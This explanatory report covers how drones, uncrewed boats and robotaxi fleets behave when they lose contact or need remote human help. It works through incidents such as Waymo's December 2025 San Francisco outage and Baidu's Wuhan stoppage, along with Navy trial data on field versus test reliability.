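One response is to standardise the behaviour. The US standards body RTCA has published lost-link procedures meant to let pilots and controllers anticipate what any drone will do without knowing its type or operator, according to Unmanned Airspace's *RTCA publishes new guidance for UAS*. Another response is to alert controllers immediately. CANSO, the trade association of air traffic control providers, asked for a dedicated code, 7400, in its *Proposal on Issuance of a Secondary Surveillance Radar (SSR) Special Purpose Code* (2020). A drone's transponder would send this code to radar screens when the drone had lost its link.

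### What each fallback assumes

Operators usually choose before the trip what the vehicle will do if it loses contact. The autopilot software ArduPilot can make a drone helicopter land on the spot, fly straight home, retrace its outward path or take no action, and it can let a drone on a pre-planned mission carry on. The options in *Failsafes (ArduPilot)*, a guide to setting them in the QGroundControl program, vary by vehicle type because vehicles differ in what they can do safely without help.

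| Fallback | Aircraft | Boat | Underwater vehicle | Ground robot | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | Flies the planned route | Sails the planned route | Completes the dive | Drives the planned route | The plan is still safe and the sensors work |
| Hold | Hovers or circles | Keeps its place with its engines | Circles at a set depth | Waits | The link will return before the energy runs out |
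| Return | Flies to a stored point | Sails to a stored point | Heads for a meeting point | Retraces its tracks | The vehicle knows its position, the way is clear and home has not moved |
| Land or stop | Lands below | Drifts or anchors | Surfaces | Brakes | The place where it stops is safe |
| End the mission | Cuts its engine or opens a parachute | Shuts down | Drops a weight and floats up | Cuts its power | Carrying on would do more harm |

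Lost contact is easiest to handle for a ground robot, because it can stop without using much energy. It may still block a corridor or, as robotaxis have done during outages, a road junction. A boat that stops its engine drifts with the wind and current. At half a metre per second it travels 1.8 km in an hour, possibly onto rocks. If it holds its position instead, it burns fuel, as a circling aircraft does.

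Underwater vehicles routinely lose contact with their operators. Seawater absorbs most radio signals within a few metres, so the vehicles communicate by sound, which travels at about 1,500 metres per second. At a distance of 3 km, a message and its reply spend a total of 4 seconds in transit. Designers therefore tend to treat continuing without contact as normal operation rather than an emergency measure. A vehicle can regain radio contact and satellite positioning by surfacing, unless there is ice or a ship overhead.

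Returning home depends on the most assumptions. The drone under the bridge had a clear route home only if it didn't climb first. Wind can also make the energy calculation wrong. A drone with an airspeed of 15 metres per second and an 8 metre-per-second tailwind flies out at 23 metres per second over the ground. It returns against the same wind at only 7, so the trip back takes more than three times as long.

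#### A home that moves

Suppose a drone takes off from a ship sailing at 10 knots, loses its link, and returns to its launch coordinates 30 minutes after take-off. The ship has travelled 5 nautical miles by then, so the drone misses it by about 9 km. If the drone lands there as instructed, it lands in the sea. Even if it could calculate the ship's position, it would need almost 16 minutes to catch up at 15 metres per second, because the ship keeps sailing, and many small drones would not have enough battery left.

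The ship can update the drone's home point by sending its position during the flight, but once the link fails, the error in the stored position grows by about 300 m every minute. The drone can extrapolate from the ship's last known course and speed, but this works only if the ship maintains both. If the ship turns by 30 degrees just after the link fails, the estimate is off by 1.6 km after ten minutes. The crew could avoid this by keeping to an agreed course whenever contact is lost, if traffic and weather allow.

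### When the fallback goes wrong

On 17 April 2017, a pilot on a ship in the North Sea was flying a drone for inspection work. According to AAIB's *Falcon 8 Trinity Asctec, (UAS) BAS-02* (2017), which relies on the pilot's own report, the drone hovered normally about 20 m from the ship and held its position when the pilot switched it to GPS mode. About 30 m from the ship, it appeared to enter "Come Home High", an emergency mode that indicates a lost link. The pilot switched to height mode and then to manual mode, but neither restored control, and the drone descended into the sea.

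The operator recovered the drone, and the manufacturer found no fault in it, its software or the ground station. Range can't explain a lost link at 30 m. A failed link would explain why the pilot's mode changes had no effect, but not why a drone in a mode for flying home came down in the water. The pilot inferred the mode from the drone's behaviour, so some other failure may have looked like a lost link.

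On 2 August 2010, the US Navy lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River, Maryland. The aircraft was programmed to return to base if it lost contact, but it flew north-west instead and entered restricted airspace around Washington. A Navy captain quoted in The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) gave the distance as 23 miles. FlightGlobal (2010) gives it as "32km (20nm)", but 20 nautical miles is 37 km, which matches the captain's figure. The aircraft was still about 40 miles from the city, a Navy spokesman said in CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*.

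The operators regained control by switching to another ground station. The Navy found what it called a software anomaly that had kept the aircraft from following its lost-link procedure. It restricted further flights and wrote a software fix. The Register reports that an operator's action also contributed, but does not make clear what the action was. The Fire Scout fleet had by then flown more than 1,000 hours, but ordinary flights rarely use the lost-link software, so those hours were weak evidence that it worked.

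A similar gap contributed to the accident in Brixton. When the wind pushed the drone out of position, it tried to return home and land. A position warning combined with the return routine to trigger a software error. The drone began to land away from home, lost its link and hit a tree. The manufacturer had known about the error since December 2016, more than a year before the accident, according to Aerossurance's *Software Bug and High Winds Down Drone*.

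The longest of these flights is the least understood. On 31 January 2017, soldiers training at Fort Huachuca in southern Arizona launched a Shadow, an Army surveillance drone with a 20-foot wingspan, and lost contact soon afterwards. They searched nearby, and the Army concluded that the drone had probably broken up. Nine days later a hiker found it in a tree near Denver, Colorado. That March, Stars and Stripes' *Questions hover over Army drone's 630-mile odyssey across western US* reported that it had flown about 630 miles (roughly 1,000 km) outside the Army's control, although its link reaches only 77 miles.

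The Shadow can return to its launch point if it loses its link. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on uncrewed systems policy, suggested that this function might have failed and that the drone "just kept flying on the heading" it last had. The radar track only partly fits that explanation, because the drone flew east into New Mexico and then turned sharply north, long after it had lost contact. It covered about 400 miles in the first 5 hours and 10 minutes. At that speed, the whole journey would have taken a little over eight hours, close to the drone's nine-hour endurance, so it may have flown until its fuel ran out. The Army had not published a cause at the time of the report.

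Accident reports focus on failures, but Scharre said that losing a link is not unusual and that designers allow for it. The Tekever drone handled a lost link successfully on 17 January 2023. It was patrolling the English Channel for the UK Border Force when its main satellite link dropped out at 13:46. It switched to its return mode and followed a route the operator had planned to avoid other traffic, staying inside its reserved airspace. About two minutes later the backup satellite channel came online. The pilot flew the drone closer to base to pick up radio and mobile links as well, and it landed normally that afternoon.

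The AAIB traced the fault to the satellite antenna, but not to a particular part of it. The backup used a different service provider, and the drone had six data links in total, so the failure of one provider or ground radio could not cut them all. The fault affected neither navigation nor the stored route, which also helped. The operator planned for later versions to switch on the backup automatically whenever fewer than two links were available, which should shorten the time without contact.

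### Jamming and onboard autonomy

Jamming undermines the usual fallbacks. An enemy can keep it up for hours, so a drone that holds its position may use up its battery waiting for the link to return. Flying home is difficult without satellite positioning, and the aircraft's motion sensors can replace it only briefly. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² in measured acceleration becomes a position error of 18 m after one minute and 1.8 km after ten. An enemy can also easily keep away a drone that turns back whenever it meets jamming. The argument for more autonomy is that a vehicle able to navigate by its own cameras and finish its task doesn't need the link.

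One objection is that this removes human correction when the vehicle may need it most. Scharre warned that "when programming is pushed outside its parameters, things can fall apart really fast", and that people may have little ability to take back control without a signal. Bad weather makes the problem worse, since a storm that disrupts the link may also obscure the cameras' view. The Fire Scout incident supports the objection. The aircraft's software was taking it the wrong way, and people regained control only because they found another means of contacting it.

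Other accidents show that operators can fail to correct a vehicle, or make things worse, even with a working link. The crew of Watchkeeper WK050 crashed the drone by cutting its engine while it was climbing away safely. In Australia in 2019, a ScanEagle survey drone took off with a partly blocked airspeed tube. Its permit required two separate fail-safes for a lost link, but a lost link did not cause the crash. The pilots were working through a checklist for making the autopilot disregard the false airspeed when the drone stalled for the third time and hit the ground, less than four minutes after launch (ATSB, *Collision with terrain involving an Insitu ScanEagle X200 unmanned aircraft system*, 2019). People help most when they have information that the vehicle lacks and enough time to use it, as the Fire Scout's operators did.

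The US Navy has tried the autonomous approach at sea. In a Navy release of 14 October, published by Seapower Magazine as *Navy Flies Drones Without GPS, Lands Autonomously on Moving Ships* (2026), the Navy's aircraft test centre at Patuxent River reports that a small drone flew mission tasks and landed on a pitching vessel without satellite positioning or pilot control. The drone uses a camera to recognise the ship's shape, and its software predicts how the deck will rise and fall so that it can touch down gently. Engineers first tested the software indoors over a scale model of a patrol craft. The ship needs no special radar or landing equipment.

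This partly solves the problem of a moving home, because the drone lands on the ship it can see rather than at stored coordinates. But the drone still has to get close enough to see the ship. In an image 1,280 pixels wide that covers 90 degrees, a ship 100 m long and 9 km away is only about 9 pixels across.

The demonstration tested landing on a moving deck without satellite positioning or a pilot. The Navy did not report the wave height, light level, visibility, or number of attempts and failures, so there is no basis for estimating how often the system would succeed in fog, darkness or heavy seas. It also didn't make clear whether the team jammed the satellite signals or did without them. If the command link were jammed too and someone walked onto the deck during the final approach, the crew could not order the drone to climb away, and it would have to recognise the person itself.

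## What happens when a whole fleet needs human help at once?

A driverless car that cannot determine how to proceed can stop and send a request for remote assistance. This usually works well for one car, because traffic can steer around it and someone is free to respond. If hundreds of cars in the same city stop at once, they can block whole streets, and most of them have to wait for help.

Hundreds of cars are very unlikely to need help at once by coincidence, but one problem can affect a whole fleet because its cars run the same software, rely on the same maps and mobile networks, and drive past the same traffic lights. In August 2024, for example, the Chinese company Baidu suspended its robotaxis (driverless taxis) in Wuhan because of a map fault, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

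### A worked example of the queue

The numbers in this example are invented. A company has 800 cars on the road and 20 remote operators, each of whom can handle one request a minute. On an ordinary day, each car needs help once every five hours of driving. That makes about 2.7 requests a minute across the fleet, so fewer than three operators are busy on average. If the cars' problems are independent, the chance that more than 20 cars need help at any given moment is roughly one in a trillion, and the company might reasonably think it has too many operators.

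Then a power cut turns off the traffic lights, and each car needs help after every five minutes of driving. The operators can answer 20 requests a minute, so they take 800/20 = 40 minutes to help every car once. In each 40-minute cycle, a car drives for five minutes and is stopped for about 35, including the minute an operator spends helping it. At any moment, about 100 cars are driving and 700 are stopped.

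The queue also forms quickly. If the first requests from the 800 cars are spread evenly over five minutes, they arrive at 160 a minute. By the end, the operators have answered about 100 cars, and about 700 are waiting.

The same operators could comfortably keep up with 100 cars, so a company that has handled several small power cuts without trouble has little evidence that it can handle a large one.

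### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

Waymo runs about 1,000 robotaxis in San Francisco. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut off power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, and many traffic lights went dark.

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Sometimes a car also asks a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. Three days after the outage, Waymo wrote in its blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. It also wrote that the outage had caused a spike in confirmation requests, and that the resulting backlog had delayed answers and added to congestion.

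Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The city replied with its own records in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The two filings give the following timeline.

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Waymo's cars detect the first dark signals | Waymo |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic | SFMTA |
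| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual level | Waymo |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car, which delays its arrival by 40 minutes | SFMTA |
| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for another fire, and a Waymo car blocks one of their units | SFMTA |
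| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service | Waymo |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives the most reports about driverless cars | SFMTA |

The filing does not explain why the surge came five hours after the first dark traffic signals. The sun set at about 4:55 p.m., so darkness may have lowered the cars' confidence, but increasing congestion or the spread of the outage could also explain the timing.

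Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. At a city hearing in March, officials said that people had to collect at least 63 cars. The county transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), confused stops with cars when it wrote in its account of the hearing that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled.

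Waymo's vehicles made about one long stop for every four or five of the 7,000 dark signals they crossed, although Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

City records list 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a Waymo car blocked a bus or other transit vehicle, in one case for 41 minutes. SFMTA believes the true number was much higher because its staff were too busy to record everything, but it admits it can't fully separate the cars' effects from those of the power cut.

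Dispatchers also had to wait on the telephone line that Waymo provides for emergency services. They called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually rang Waymo's chief executive to ask for the cars to be taken off the road. In June 2025, dispatchers called the same line five times without getting an effective response.

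#### Was it a failure of management?

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving car safety, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because the company could not handle so many cars needing help at once. He said it should have suspended service as soon as the cars started having problems.

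Waymo's later timeline supports Koopman's criticism of the delay. The company waited 55 minutes after requests surged, and in the worked example 700 cars are waiting after five minutes. It is harder to say whether Waymo should have acted earlier in the afternoon, when by its own account the cars were crossing dark signals without notable problems. Koopman's distinction between management and software is also not clear-cut, since the rule that a car must wait for an answer is part of its software.

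Waymo described the situation as a novel challenge, a view that Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, had already rejected in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). "This is not an edge case," she said, because California often loses power. Waymo said it had introduced its confirmation checks when it had fewer cars, and that they had worked in smaller outages. It knew about power cuts but had apparently not worked out how a large one would affect a larger fleet.

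Some experts who spoke to Axios suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, suggested two other possibilities, that the cars might have rejected the advice they received or that Waymo might have managed its queue badly. Waymo's account points to the queue and does not mention mobile coverage. Most of the stopped cars eventually drove on, which suggests they could still receive answers, but a patchy connection may have added to the delays.

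Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so it matters which car gets help first. An operator who clears a car to go achieves nothing if the robotaxi in front of it is still waiting. In the worked example, if a quarter of the answers are wasted this way, useful capacity falls from 20 to 15 answers a minute and the wait grows from 35 to about 48 minutes. More cars may then get stuck behind the waiting ones and ask for help too. Smith argues that a company has to manage its fleet as one system instead of treating every car separately.

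#### What Waymo changed

Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Staff can also mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. At the March hearing the company apologised and described more training for the people who answer the emergency line, along with a system for prioritising problems. It declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars, so outsiders cannot calculate how large a surge it could handle.

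These changes deal mainly with power cuts, but the next mass stoppage had a different cause. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic near the Golden Gate Bridge, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Some ran out of charge, which an operator's advice couldn't fix, and had to be towed.

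### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, had hundreds of cars in Wuhan. Police received the first reports of stopped cars at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March, according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic police officer who said that at least 100 cars were affected. Some stopped on fast ring roads, where other vehicles rear-ended several of them. Police reported no injuries.

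The doors still opened, but some passengers did not dare to get out into the traffic. One of them, Lu Guanggu, described the evening to the news site Jiemian (Wang, 2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*). Lu's car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road, and calls to customer service went unanswered. After about half an hour, a recorded message in the car gave the cause as a "network issue". The journey normally takes 20 minutes but took nearly two hours.

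Police attributed the outage to a suspected system failure, which is too vague to identify the cause. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) states, without naming a source, that the cars lost communication with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping where they were. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also thought a communication breakdown more likely than a fault in the driving software, because so many cars had stopped at the same time. But a bad software update could also stop many cars at once, and the analysts in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) considered a flaw in the system's algorithms possible.

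Lu's experience fits a lost connection fairly well. The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system had responded, so it was apparently able to drive and needed only an instruction or a restored link. But Baidu had hundreds of cars in the city, and about 100 reportedly stopped. If the whole cloud platform had failed, more might have stopped, unless the rest were parked at the time.

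On 2 April, Wuhan's transport bureau promised to publish the results of its investigation. Nearly four months later, neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the cause, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). In early September, FintecDaily reported that Baidu had still not explained what went wrong or what it had fixed. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, came closest to an explanation in May, when he spoke of "complexities that only emerge at larger scale" but did not mention Wuhan (MarketBeat, *Baidu Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). The lost connection is therefore plausible but not officially confirmed as the cause.

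Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service on 1 April. Regulators then stopped issuing new robotaxi licences across China and told local governments to review safety, according to unnamed sources cited in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). The review ended in late June and licensing gradually resumed. Residents saw Apollo Go cars in Wuhan again from early July, some with safety drivers. By 3 August, passengers could book them in three districts, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

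The service returned mainly to outlying areas with simpler traffic. On 18 August Baidu also updated its terms of use, which now list network faults, lost communications and power failures among the risks passengers accept when they order a car. The new terms may help Baidu in a dispute with a passenger, but they don't help the drivers behind a stopped car.

### Comparing the remedies

The table compares how much different changes would shorten the queue for the invented fleet. The first row is the original case, and each of the other rows changes one number.

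| Situation | Wait for each request | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|
| 800 cars, 20 operators, help needed every 5 minutes of driving | 35 minutes | 700 |
| Help needed every 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 600 |
| Help needed every 40 minutes | 1 minute | About 20 |
| 40 operators | 15 minutes | 600 |
| 160 operators | 1 minute | About 130 |
| 400 cars | 15 minutes | 300 |

#### Fewer requests

Halving the number of requests per minute of driving hardly shortens the wait, because the operators are still fully occupied and the cars soon rejoin the queue. Cutting requests to an eighth removes the queue. Waymo's blackout marking could therefore help a great deal or very little, depending on how many requests it prevents.

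It also removes a safety check. Suppose, to use another invented figure, that a car wrongly decides to cross one dark signal in 1,000. Over 7,000 crossings it would make seven such mistakes, some of which an operator might have caught. The four-way-stop rule is also wrong when a police officer is directing traffic at a dark signal, as happened in San Francisco. In November 2026 Waymo recalled its cars for a software update because they had trouble at manually controlled intersections, as Hogan reported in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*.

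#### Local decisions

If the cars have lost contact with the operators, as may have happened in Wuhan, neither extra staff nor a better queue can help. The cars have to operate without human help, which a draft Chinese national standard would require when communication fails. A car that can drive with its own sensors and computer could at least finish crossing an intersection or leave a fast road. This works less well when the event that cuts the link also obscures the sensors' view, as a wildfire might.

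#### Reserve staff

Extra operators can handle any problem that a person can solve remotely, including ones nobody predicted. But the invented fleet would need about 160 of them to avoid a queue, and on an ordinary day fewer than three would be busy. A company with fleets in several cities could share its reserve, since San Francisco and Phoenix don't usually lose power at the same time. The reserve would have to be available within minutes, and a software fault that affected every city at once would overwhelm it.

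Emergency services need their own line to the company, with staff who don't also handle requests from the cars. Otherwise the people trying to clear a path for an ambulance wait longest when the most cars are stuck.

#### Early suspension

Taking cars off the road shortens the queue and leaves fewer cars to block the streets, but it has to happen very early. In the worked example, 280 cars are already waiting two minutes after the surge begins. If the company suspends service after five minutes, the operators need another 35 minutes to clear the 700 cars in the queue, even if each car needs only one answer to reach a parking place. In San Francisco, most reports came in after Waymo had suspended its service.

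A company that suspends service at every small surge in requests will often do so needlessly and leave passengers without transport. During the San Francisco outage, trains and light rail were also running reduced service, so some passengers had few alternatives. Waymo's alert should help it decide faster whether to suspend service, but the company has not published the level of requests that triggers the alert.

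Koopman suggested that Waymo rehearse disasters at its test sites and invite city officials. SFMTA wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and exercises to test them. A rehearsal would show how long a suspension takes, which is hard to predict because the cars get in each other's way.

#### Moving to a safe place first

Zhu said that the Wuhan cars should ideally have pulled over instead of stopping in traffic lanes. Pulling over is the only one of the remedies that makes waiting less dangerous, so it helps even when the cause is unknown and nobody answers.

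Smith has been pressing for SAE's definition of a minimal risk condition to include a minimum standard of this kind. A level 4 system on SAE's scale must reach that condition without human help. Smith says a car arguably belongs at level 3, which relies on a person to take over, if it simply pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not.

A single car can usually find somewhere to pull over, but a fleet may not. At 6 metres each, 800 cars need 4.8 kilometres of kerb, and most of the kerb in a busy district is already occupied. Some elevated roads have no hard shoulder, so a car there may have to drive on to the next exit. The company could reserve car parks in advance and assign each car a space before its link fails. It would have to divide the cars among several car parks, because sending them all to one would cause another jam at the entrance.

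## How much worse do systems perform in the field than in tests?

Waymo's confirmation checks had worked in small power cuts before they failed in a large one. If engineers knew how much worse systems usually perform in the field than in tests, they could use test results to estimate how often a system would fail in real use. There is no reliable general figure, because a fair comparison needs the same system in both settings, the same definition of failure, and a record of the hours or missions in which the failures occurred, and these are rarely all available.

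Failure totals can be misleading unless they are divided by hours of operation. For example, a boat that fails twice in 100 hours of trials and ten times in its first 5,000 hours of service has five times as many failures in service, but only a tenth as many per hour. Definitions of failure also differ. A trial team may record every time someone took control, whereas the public usually hears about a boat in service only if it hits something.

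The system itself often changes too. The MQ-25 is a carrier-based drone that the US Navy wants for refuelling other aircraft. To support a production decision, the Navy planned to use data from flights between 2019 and 2021 of a prototype owned by the manufacturer, Boeing. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, judged these data inadequate for several reasons. The prototype's structure, fuel system and communications differed from those of the planned aircraft. Boeing also flew it from its own ground station, while the fleet would use one made by Lockheed Martin. Crews' mistakes depend partly on their displays, so a new ground station alone could change how often the aircraft surprises them.

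Flights by small research drones allow test and field performance to be compared more closely, and the drones didn't consistently do worse outdoors. Singh and colleagues' infrared drone did at least as well in a dark forest as indoors, and Velmurugan and colleagues' ultrasound drone had forest results within the range of its indoor results. But the researchers chose where and when to fly, so the forest flights were also tests.

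### A robot in a burned chemical plant

Emergency crews can't choose their conditions. *Lessons from the Field* (Lichtenfeld, Bark et al., 2026) describes a robot mission at a German chemical plant that caught fire in November 2024. Two weeks later, a highly explosive gas was found in a damaged reactor. A shock could set it off, so the plant stopped production and kept people about 200 metres away. To make the reactor safe, a robot had to turn a valve beside it by at least 45 degrees to let in an inert gas, though turning the valve might itself cause an explosion.

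The team chose a commercial robot small enough for people to carry up the building's narrow staircase. Its operators controlled it from outside the danger zone, using its cameras and a radio link with two repeaters on nearby roofs. Beforehand, they practised on a similar valve in another building and found that the robot could reach the valve but might tip over. The plant's workshop therefore made an extension for the arm, with a loop of metal rope at the end that could catch the lever even if the operators' aim was slightly off.

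The operators needed about ten minutes to drive the robot a short distance through a dark building, past debris on the floor and metal hanging from the ceiling. A member of the plant's crisis team watched the video with them and pointed out the right reactor and valve, and the robot opened the valve.

The fire brigade also planned to fly a drone inside the building to give the operators a second view, but too little of the radio signal got through the structure, so its crew aborted the flight. They instead used a second drone outside to film a meter that confirmed the gas was flowing.

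The researchers also had to leave behind their most advanced equipment, a sensor box they had built for the robot. It contained lidar, thermal cameras, depth cameras and computers, with software to help an operator search a building. The box needed Wi-Fi, which the team could not set up over that distance in the time available, and it had no protection against water or corrosive fumes. Conditions inside the building damaged even the commercial robot's seals and tracks.

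Lichtenfeld and colleagues argue that their software would have made the drive easier. That seems likely, since they already knew where the reactor was and the robot could have driven itself towards it. They are less confident about object-recognition software, because its training images rarely include things that have burned or melted.

The sensor box never ran during this emergency, so it has no failure rate for it, however well it had performed in the laboratory. A count of what went wrong during the mission would include one aborted drone flight but leave out the box. A single mission also can't show how often such robots succeed, especially since teams may be more likely to write up missions that went well.

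### Four uncrewed ships in the Pacific

From August 2023 to January 2024, the US Navy sent four prototype uncrewed ships, *Sea Hunter*, *Seahawk*, *Mariner* and *Ranger*, from California across the Pacific and back. The Navy's *Integrated Battle Problem 23.2 Concludes as Unmanned Surface Vessels Return to Homeport* (2024) reports that they covered 46,651 nautical miles, mostly under automatic control. Navy Times (2024) reported that each spent up to 50 days at sea at a time. Although the ships were designed to run without a crew, people stayed on board to watch the systems and step in if needed.

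Captain Scot Searles, the programme manager, described the results at a conference in early 2024. DefenseScoop's *Navy pursuing fixes for robo-ships after observing ‘inappropriate’ interactions at sea* reports that the ships had at least 183 encounters with other vessels in which the international collision rules applied. In more than 80% of them, the software responded as expected. In about half of the rest, it obeyed the rules but still did something unexpected, which is an automation surprise for the other ship's crew. Searles compared this to a self-driving car that suddenly brakes on a motorway for something it has detected.

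Searles called the remaining 14 responses, about 8% of the total, inappropriate. In one case, rough seas favoured a heading on which the sensors detected more and more vessels that weren't there, and the ship kept manoeuvring to avoid them. Heavy rain could have a similar effect by making a wave or a rain cloud look solid. In another case, a blocked antenna created a blind spot, and when a vessel came out of it, the ship did not respond as quickly as the person in charge on board wanted.

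The crews intervened 157 times. The Navy excluded 109 of these because they concerned communications equipment or the crew's convenience, such as wanting to go faster than the software would. Excluding them is reasonable for judging the software's steering, but less so for judging an uncrewed ship. Someone on board had to fix some of the communications faults, for example by reloading encryption keys. Without a crew, such a fault could have left the ship with no link until someone reached it.

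DefenseScoop gives the causes of the other 48 interventions, which Searles called "interventions of concern".

| Cause | Interventions |
|---|---|
| Sensing and perception | 17 |
| Hull, mechanical and electrical systems | 11 |
| Manoeuvring decisions | 9 |
| Weather and other causes | 11 |

*Stormy seas* (Valenti, 2024) includes the nine manoeuvring cases in the 17 attributed to sensing. The causes listed in that article would then cover only 34 of the 48 interventions, so DefenseScoop's count, which lists the manoeuvring cases separately, is more likely to be right.

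#### How often did people have to step in?

The published rates conflict because they imply different totals for hours sailed. DefenseScoop quotes Searles as saying that an intervention of concern happened about once every 42 hours, which for 48 interventions implies about 2,000 hours. Valenti reports in *SAS 2024* that the figure at a later briefing was one intervention of any kind every 28 hours, which for 157 interventions implies about 4,400 hours.

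The total of 4,400 hours is more believable than 2,000. To cover 46,651 nautical miles, the ships would have had to average 10.6 knots over 4,400 hours or 23 knots over 2,000, and the Navy's prototypes averaged about 10 knots over two years of trials. If 4,400 hours is right, there was an intervention of concern every 92 hours on average, or nearly four days.

At the later briefing, Searles said that autonomy problems required a person to intervene about once every four days, but only about once every 12 days in good weather. He used the 12-day figure to describe the autonomy's reliability. Valenti objects in *Stormy seas* that the four-day figure is the relevant one, because a navy also has to sail in bad weather. Valenti also reports that many industry experts say current software still has trouble telling whitecaps from obstacles.

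The objection is sound, and the 12-day figure may not be a rate for good weather. Sensing and manoeuvring problems together caused 26 interventions. Removing the 17 for sensing leaves nine, about a third as many, which would lengthen the time between interventions from four days to nearly 12. If the Navy calculated the figure this way, it left out the failures caused by bad weather but kept the hours the ships spent in it.

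A proper comparison would need the hours spent in each kind of weather, which neither briefing seems to have included, but we can still estimate a rough range. If all 17 sensing interventions happened in bad weather and the nine manoeuvring ones were spread evenly over the voyage, people had to intervene 1 + 17/(9*f*) times as often in bad weather as in good, where *f* is the fraction of the time the weather was bad.

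| Share of time in bad weather | Interventions in bad weather compared with good |
|---|---|
| Half | About 5 times as often |
| A fifth | About 10 times as often |
| A tenth | About 20 times as often |

These ratios are probably too high, because some of the sensing problems may have happened on calm days. Searles said only that the problems depended strongly on the weather. The ratios don't depend on which total of hours is correct. The Navy could replace the table with one number by publishing how long the ships spent in rough weather.

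Searles also said that the prototypes had no collisions, "real or simulated", in nearly 10,000 hours under automatic control. This is encouraging, but people were on board to prevent collisions. During the Pacific voyage, the ships' masters disabled the vessels 13 times but described fewer than half of those occasions as actual concerns. Searles suggested that human captains can be over-cautious, and some of them probably were. Neither of Valenti's articles explains "simulated". If it means that engineers replayed each intervention to see what the ship would have done alone, the record is much stronger evidence for the software.

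### Three accidents during tests

Smaller, faster drone boats have had more visible trouble. On 23 June 2025, during a Navy test off California, a support boat was towing a drone boat made by BlackSea Technologies when the drone suddenly accelerated, capsizing the support boat and throwing its captain into the water. The captain was unhurt. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) attributes the acceleration to "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on".

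In another test the following month, a drone boat made by Saronic stalled. While Navy staff were trying to diagnose a software problem, a BlackSea boat approached at high speed, hit a wave, rose out of the water and went over the stationary boat's foredeck.

*The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters investigation carried by Dawn, cites an anonymous person with direct knowledge of both accidents. This person blamed software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of those suppliers. The unit did not explain why, and L3Harris said it stood behind its product.

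Connecting equipment from different companies is a common difficulty. Rear Admiral Carlos Sardiello commanded US forces in a large multinational exercise in 2025. He said integrating so many autonomous and robotic systems was the hardest part of putting the exercise together, according to Fabey's *UNITAS 25 provides lessons for integrating unmanned systems in hybrid fleet*.

The third accident happened in Baltimore on 7 August 2024, when a 16-foot autonomous boat hit a 27-foot rowing boat on the Patapsco River. The rower jumped into the water moments before the impact, which destroyed the rowing boat. The US Coast Guard published its findings in January 2026. Professional Mariner's *Autonomous vessel was in test mode when it struck rowing scull* reports that the test required the crew to disable the boat's anti-collision system. A reduced crew was observing from another boat just north of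 the collision.

| Accident | Software | People | Sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore, August 2024 | Anti-collision system switched off for the test | Reduced crew observing | No reported role |
| Tow, June 2025 | Unspecified failures, according to the anonymous source | Accidental command started the engine | No reported role |
| Collision, July 2025 | One boat stalled | Unspecified errors, according to the same source | A wave lifted the moving boat just before impact |

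The wave was probably not the main cause of the July collision, though it may have made it more spectacular, because the boat was already heading towards a stationary vessel at high speed. The published accounts do not explain why. Its sensors may have missed the other boat, its software may have ignored it, or a person may have been steering.

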